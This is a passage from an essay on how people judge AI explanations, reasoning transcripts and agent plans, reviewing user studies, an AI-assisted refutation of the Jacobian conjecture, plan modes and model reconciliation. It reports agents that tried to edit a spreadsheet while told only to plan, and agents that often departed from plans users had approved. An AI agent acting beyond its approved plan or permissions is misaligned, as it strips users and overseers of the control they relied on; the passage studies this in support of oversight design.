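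The two companies' sample summaries show how much a summary's value depends on the question. In Anthropic's example, the task is to find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The summary lists three divisions with their remainders and gives the answer 21, and anyone can check each line. In OpenAI's example, the task is to name the capital of France. The summary includes remarks that the question is straightforward, that Paris is a well-known fact, and that a hint of the city's charm might be nice, although a direct answer is the priority. These remarks describe how the model supposedly deliberated, which readers can't check, and they aren't evidence that the capital is Paris.

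### Guessing which step mattered

A reader who gets the full text still has to work out how its steps fit together. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They used transcripts in which two downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning clearly changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

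In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to pick the one influential sentence from four earlier ones, shortened here:

- **A:** James is doing sprints.
- **B:** He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 m.
- **C:** Let me break this down step by step.
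- **D:** Let's understand the components here.

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. The model could presumably still get that distance from the question after B was deleted. When C was deleted instead, the model started a different sentence ("So first, maybe I should find..."), and participants saw that opening as a hint.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions and got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or experience of AI. Even the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

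On Qwen-3's transcripts, people got 21% right, which is worse than guessing. They were probably following the logic of the argument, but the model can often produce a step without the sentence that logically supports it.

This is good evidence that people cannot recover a model's process by reading its transcript. MYCIN's users could type HOW instead. But the test is less relevant to whether people can check an answer. Deleting C changed how the model laid out its solution, which doesn't affect whether James runs 540 metres. The models solved every problem in the test correctly, and a reader who misunderstood why one sentence followed another could still have checked the arithmetic.

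### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Most users want to know whether to believe the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers with short explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The explanations were ordinary replies written after the answer was chosen, so they were closer to justifications than to reasoning transcripts.

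To measure discrimination, the researchers in effect picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random and checked which had received the higher estimate. Someone who cannot tell them apart will rate the right one higher 50% of the time. Participants did so about 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so these probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

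In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version stated only the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong, which in signal detection terms is a change in response criterion but not in sensitivity. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence.

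Changing the wording was more promising. People believed an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" than if it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct, and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, since no participants had received only matched wording. Still, it suggests that a short, accurate statement of uncertainty can help the reader more than another eighty words of reasons.

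### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured decisions directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI system that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as the system.

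| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first two differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with the right answers and lowering it with the wrong ones.

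Those sources were real and mostly accurate, but users cannot count on that. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased people's trust in an answer even when they gave it little support. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the system was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people click more.

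An explanation can also contain evidence that its answer is wrong. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions therefore helped some people reject wrong answers, but most people still accepted them.

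Explanations made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was right and had no sources, people said they would probably ask one in 71% of cases without an explanation and 28% with one. The drop was almost as large when the answer was wrong. This is awkward for the researchers who had wanted explanation to be a dialogue, because a fluent first reply may end the conversation that would have exposed the mistake.

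Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step working encouraged some of them to think so.

### Showing people the transcript itself

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used real reasoning transcripts. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so that participants could follow the material but seldom solve it. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

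| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full transcript | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the transcript | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read transcripts accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their judgements were as accurate overall as those of the group that read two-sided arguments. These results are more favourable to transcripts than the paper's conclusion that they are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. But the transcripts did not help people reject wrong answers, whereas the two-sided arguments and, to a smaller extent, the summaries did.

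The one-sided argument is the clearest case of mixed effects. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones by about 4. A different model wrote the argument to defend an answer that had already been given, much as REX did.

All of these comparisons are uncertain because each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, a gap as large as the one between 21.0 and 6.2 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The experiment isn't strong evidence that transcripts help readers, but it also gives no good reason to think they are useless.

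The test also used a model that was wrong half the time. If a model were right in 95 cases out of 100, readers who judged like the transcript group would catch about two of the five wrong answers and reject about 24 right ones. They would presumably trust the model more once they noticed how often it was right, and would then catch fewer mistakes.

### Finding a planted mistake

Transcripts look more useful when the reader has a definite error to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people inspect step-by-step solutions from GPT-5 in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. With plain step-by-step text, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound solutions. They told faulty solutions from sound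 ones much better than participants did in any of the experiments on accepting answers.

The task was also easier, because each faulty solution had exactly one mistake, and it was on the page. When a neighbour's opinion influences a model but doesn't appear in its transcript, there is no faulty step to find. The task also produced few judgments, because each person judged each format only once. The formats were not all tested in the same way, since for one of the three types of problem the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats.

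Even so, the result is consistent with the contradiction about Brazil. People can use a model's written steps to catch errors when the steps contain something they can check, such as a sum or a clash between two statements. The householder with the damp wall can therefore check only the parts of the transcript that require no knowledge of walls.

### What people prefer and what helps them

In Lim's study, slightly more people preferred a format that set out a plan and then carried it out than preferred the plain format. With the plan format, participants found the planted error only 57% of the time and reported an error in 19% of sound solutions. People choosing the best format for critical evaluation most often picked one that divided the problem into smaller questions, and that format had the highest rate of false alarms.

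Helpfulness ratings were misleading in Palod's experiment too. Readers rated the transcript helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for the one-sided argument, which had nothing to do with how the model had reached it. When they rated a transcript helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% but judged 67% correctly.

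An unconvincing transcript was therefore a useful warning, like a report from an explainer that it can find no reason for an answer. Perhaps a model tends to write a muddled transcript when it can't work out the answer. If so, the confusion is useful evidence, even though it makes the transcript unpleasant to read, and a summariser that tidies it up removes some of that evidence. Readers correctly judged 58% of the answers when they found the summaries unhelpful.

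Lower trust does not guarantee better judgement. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked each claim in a model's answer to the evidence for it. They reported trusting the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Limited time may have been one reason, since several of them did little editing.

Reasons can matter to people even when no answer is correct. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. Each person chose between three AI advisers. The most popular, with 40% of the choices, argued from the values that mattered most to the person but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. That preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new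 tasks, and in 38% of cases they would not let any adviser act on their behalf. People evidently pay attention to an adviser's stated reasons when deciding whom to consult, but the study cannot show whether those reasons lead them to better advice.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can establish that an answer is right without relying on anyone's impression of the explanation. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader who understands the theorem's statement can accept the result without following the proof.

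In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a point and calculates a new one using only addition and multiplication, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of this map, which measures how much it stretches small regions, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial map will undo the original.

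A map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute this, because no map could send that place back to both points. The counterexample is such a map in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of its announcement, and others did so with another checker, Lean.

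The map Claude Fable found disproves the conjecture even if its transcript is incomplete or entirely misleading. Physicians and householders have no comparable way to check a diagnosis, so they have to get what assurance they can from the explanation.

Mathematicians still wanted an explanation, because checking that the map works doesn't show how anyone could have thought of it. The day after the announcement, Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen objected that the AI had supplied no explanation, and looked for one themselves. They found simple properties that account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but could not explain their coefficients. Swartout's XPLAIN had a similar gap in explaining its numerical constants.

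The mathematicians lack the kind of justification that Clancey's students needed. A counterexample in three dimensions does not by itself settle the question in two, and someone who understood why the counterexample works would have a better idea of where to look.

Some mathematicians go further and regard understanding as the purpose of their work. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics. He was welcoming the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), by one of the declaration's authors, likewise calls the expansion of human understanding the subject's primary goal. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody understands is unfinished,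 even if a computer has checked it thoroughly.

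## Plans proposed by language-model agents

Someone who reads a transcript about a damp wall can decide not to follow the advice. A language-model agent removes that protection because it does the work itself, using software tools to edit files, fill in web forms or send messages. By the time the user sees a mistake, the agent may already have deleted something. Many agents can therefore present a plan first and wait for the user to approve it.

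Programming tools such as Claude Code and Cursor call this a plan mode. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe one they built for Excel:

1. The agent reads the workbook and the conversation but cannot change the workbook.
2. If the request is ambiguous, it asks the user questions.
3. It displays a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user can edit, reorder or delete.
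4. It starts work only when the user clicks a button to execute all or part of the plan.

A model told to wait may still act too soon. In early trials, an agent with instructions for both stages sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning, so Kumar and colleagues assigned planning to a separate agent with no editing tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with the same safeguard.

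Unlike a transcript of the reasoning that leads to an answer, a plan describes actions the agent has not yet taken, so a user can remove a step they dislike. Researchers can also test a plan's fidelity more easily, because they can compare it with a log of what the agent did.

### Moving a firm's customer records

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to move 4,000 customer records from an old database to a new online system, without bothering the customers. The agent proposes this invented plan:

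1. Export all the records from the old database.
2. Merge duplicate records.
3. Switch off automatic messages in the new system.
4. Import the records.
5. Check that both systems hold the same number of records.
6. Close the old database account.

The plan is clear and its order looks sensible. Like NEOMYCIN's strategic explanations, it describes what the program will do next. But the owner would need to know much more to judge whether the plan is safe.

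| What the list omits | An example from this plan |
|---|---|
| Rejected alternatives | The firm could use both systems for a month before closing the old one. |
| Reasons for the order | Messages must be off before the import, because the new system emails every customer it adds. |
| Preconditions | Nobody may edit the old records after the export, or the new system will miss the changes. |
| Side effects | Closing the old account cuts off the invoicing program, which reads addresses from it. |
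| What would trigger a change | The agent should not close the old account if records are missing. |

Plans that programmers keep with their code seem to have a similar gap. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found no exploration of alternative designs in the plan files it examined from open-source projects.

Woods's concern about cases that depart from what the designers expected applies here when a step fails. If the import stops after 2,600 records, the agent could continue from there or start again. Starting again might create 2,600 duplicates.

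Step 5 is worse because it can fail even when everything has gone well. If the agent merges 150 duplicates, the new system should hold 3,850 records while the old one still holds 4,000. An agent that expects a mismatch might also accept 3,800 and close the old account with 50 customers missing. The owner can prevent this by asking the agent to stop before step 6, which requires no knowledge of databases.

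Adding all this information to every step would make the plan too long for most people to read. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out technical details to keep their plans easy to read and edit. A reasonable compromise is to give the preconditions, side effects and stopping conditions only for steps that are hard to undo, mainly steps 4 and 6 in this plan.

### Plausible plans that were wrong

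*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people could catch and correct an agent's mistakes. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were sound.

The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could supervise the agent's execution of it by approving, correcting or replacing each action. This made four groups of about 60 people. The table compares the group that could do neither with the group that could do both.

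| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan (neither) | Correct result (neither) | Correct result (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

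On average, people in the first group trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was flawed. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The currency plan shows how a careful reader can miss a flaw. Its second main step was to conduct the foreign exchange transactions, with buying euros and selling dollars listed underneath. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The user had to split the step in two. The tutorial had explained that each main step becomes one action, but a reader who forgot this would see nothing wrong with the plan. He et al. suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step, which would have revealed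 the missing trade.

Editing helped with the currency trades but made good plans worse. The alarm task succeeded 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not supervise its execution, and 95% of the time when they could do neither. The same problem arises when a user rejects an expert system's correct answers.

The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was sound, but the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary while carrying it out, so approving the plan could not have prevented the error. When people supervised the execution but did not edit the plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Across all groups, about a third of runs with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

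Average success was 54% with no involvement, 47% with editing only, 53% with supervision only and 56% with both. These differences were not statistically significant. Involvement increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence, without making their trust more accurate. He and colleagues concluded that involvement in execution brought more consistent benefits than involvement in planning.

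GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, which would probably carry out both trades, so the success rates are out of date. Participants' only financial stake was a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. The finding about trust is more likely to last, because better models produce fewer flawed plans but don't make the remaining flaws easier to recognise.

### Control that people like but seldom use

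Kumar and colleagues compared their plan mode with an agent that started work immediately. Twenty-four spreadsheet users tried both on open-ended tasks, such as making a household budget. Only ten changed the first plan, and only two of them edited it directly. Yet 14 spoke favourably about being able to edit it, and participants generally preferred the plan mode. The finished workbooks were similar, and almost everyone was satisfied with both versions.

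Kumar and colleagues argue that such controls have value even when people don't use them, because they improve the experience of working with the agent. That may be true for a household budget, but it is a poor argument for the customer records, because an "edit" button that makes the owner feel in control doesn't make them any safer when the agent closes the old account.

The questions the agent asked before planning seem more useful. Participants answered 88 of the 99, and their answers supplied 37% of the new requirements they gave in plan mode. They also spent fewer turns correcting the workbook afterwards (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2), although the tasks took slightly longer overall. Like the better computer advisers that Alty and Coombs observed, the agent was finding out what the problem was before solving it. In the customer records example, asking whether any other program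 uses the old database would help more than wording step 6 well.

### Whether the agent follows its own plan

Approving a plan means little if the agent then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents using three recent models followed their plans in web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks. Each model wrote a plan, which then became part of the instructions for an ordinary agent that chose one action at a time. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every step they could check in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

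Agents followed between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They followed longer plans less often. For plans with six or seven steps, like the one for the customer records, the figure ranged from 4% to 64%.

Some of these departures may have been sensible. An agent that finds no duplicates has no reason to merge any, and sticking to a plan after circumstances have changed is one of the errors Woods and colleagues saw in nuclear plant operators. But the user approved specific steps, and these results are good evidence that including those steps in an agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent will follow them.

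Oota and colleagues also tried separate programs that enforced the plan's structure, for example by giving the agent one step at a time. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Following the plan may explain only part of the gain on household tasks, because the best method there executed several plans and kept the best result. This is possible in a simulation, but a firm cannot close its old account under several plans and keep the best result.

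### Changing the plan along the way

Some designs let the user and the agent revisit the plan during the work, since nobody can foresee everything when the plan is approved. In Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which browses websites, runs code and handles files, the user edits a plan and presses "Accept Plan". If the system replans during execution, it asks the user to approve the new plan too. This gives the user and the agent a general way to handle failed steps, which Woods asked about, even when the original plan doesn't cover them.

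Magentic-UI also asks permission before taking actions that are hard to reverse. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always asks before actions in the first group, and a language model judges whether to ask before those in the second. Closing the old database account ought to trigger a request, which would give the owner another chance to notice the 50 missing customers.

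In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested their system on 162 questions that required skills such as searching the web and reading files. The system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model that had a human-written plan for each question, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of cases. The improvement therefore shows how much a user who already knows how to do the task could help, and most users could help less.

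They also watched 12 people use the system. Participants often edited plans to include their own preferences and valued being able to, but three were disappointed that the system had not adopted their changes. Five found the plans wordy or thought that single steps combined several ideas, a flaw the currency plan also had. One person noticed that the system was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website but trusted it anyway.

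Cocoa, a document editor for scientists, mixes planning with execution even more. The user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, run one step, correct its output and then change the steps that follow. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the system proposes new ones. With such a design, the owner of the firm could take over the doubtful duplicates in step 2, because the owner might know that two customers called J. Smith at the same address are father and daughter.

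In a study by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), 16 researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same agent. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat window. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use or usefulness. Because the comparison was with a chat window, the study doesn't show whether Cocoa is better than a plan that the user approves once at the start.

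Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the laboratory, most had given every step to the agent, but during that week they kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and working out what was new about an idea. Experience with an agent may help people decide which steps to hand over, though seven volunteers are too few to be sure.

### Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model

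None of these interfaces ensures that the user understands why a step is there. For example, the owner might delete step 3 because switching off messages seems unrelated to moving records. The best explanation is the one fact the owner lacks, which is that the new system emails every customer it adds.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, described how a program could find such facts. Their method starts from two models of the task, the planner's and the user's. Each model lists the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, with every action's cost, preconditions and effects. A plan can be optimal in the planner's model but look wasteful or impossible in the user's. Model reconciliation explains the plan by correcting the user's model until the plan makes sense.

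Let R be the planner's model and H the user's. Write cost(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and best(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If a plan doesn't reach the goal, its cost is infinite. The problem arises when

cost(π, R) = best(R), but cost(π, H) > best(H).

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns H into a new model H′. Every correction must agree with R, and together they must bring the plan closer to the cheapest one:

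cost(π, H′) − best(H′) < cost(π, H) − best(H).

The explanation is *complete* if it makes the plan π optimal under the corrected model H′, so that cost(π, H′) = best(H′). The program searches for the smallest set of corrections that does this.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot can topple over with its arm out would leave out the tucking. The robot's plan therefore has four actions, while the shortest plan in the person's model has three. The explanation is that the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves. Once this is added to the person's model, the shortest plan also has four actions.

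A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. The robot must also crouch before moving, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch. If the user learns the first fact but not the second, the plan seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction towards the planner's model can undo it. Here, the monotonic explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking makes the robot crouch.

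In one set of test problems, the two models differed in ten ways, but the method needed only two or three corrections to give a complete explanation. The smallest explanation is not always the best, though. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some explanations more than others even when they are equivalent under the theory.

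Computing the explanations can be slow because the program may have to try many combinations of corrections. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

The method also corrects only the user's model. If the owner knows that the invoicing program needs the old database, but the planner's model omits this, then the planner's model needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues leave room for the user to argue back, but their method does not compute the user's reply. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the user more influence by letting a question add a constraint to the problem. The owner might ask, "Why not keep the old account open until the end of the year?" The planner would then look for a plan that does so, and the owner could compare it with the original.

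### When the planner has no explicit model

Model reconciliation requires both models in a form that a program can compare. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the user's model is available in a formal planning language, but acknowledge that in practice the system would have to learn it. When the planner is a language model, its own model isn't available in that form either. Its knowledge of databases is spread across a vast collection of numbers, with no list of preconditions and effects to compare with the owner's. A program cannot calculate the optimal plan in a model that nobody has written down, so it cannot prove that a particular correction explains the plan.

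If the owner asks why step 3 is necessary, a language model may well give the right answer about the emails, but that answer is not guaranteed to address what the owner misunderstood, or to do so as briefly as possible.

Designers could have the agent list each step's preconditions and effects in the plan. The owner could then look for conflicts with what they know about the firm, and an ordinary program could check that earlier steps satisfy the preconditions of later ones. The list might not reflect how the model arrived at its plan, and it could omit the invoicing program. But most entries would be claims about the two databases that someone could check by reading the manuals or importing one test record.

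Software can also enforce some of the plan's entries. If the plan is to keep the old account open until all 3,850 records have arrived, the program that runs the agent can block the command to close the account until the count is right. This safeguard works regardless of the reasoning behind the plan, as long as the agent has no other way to close the account.
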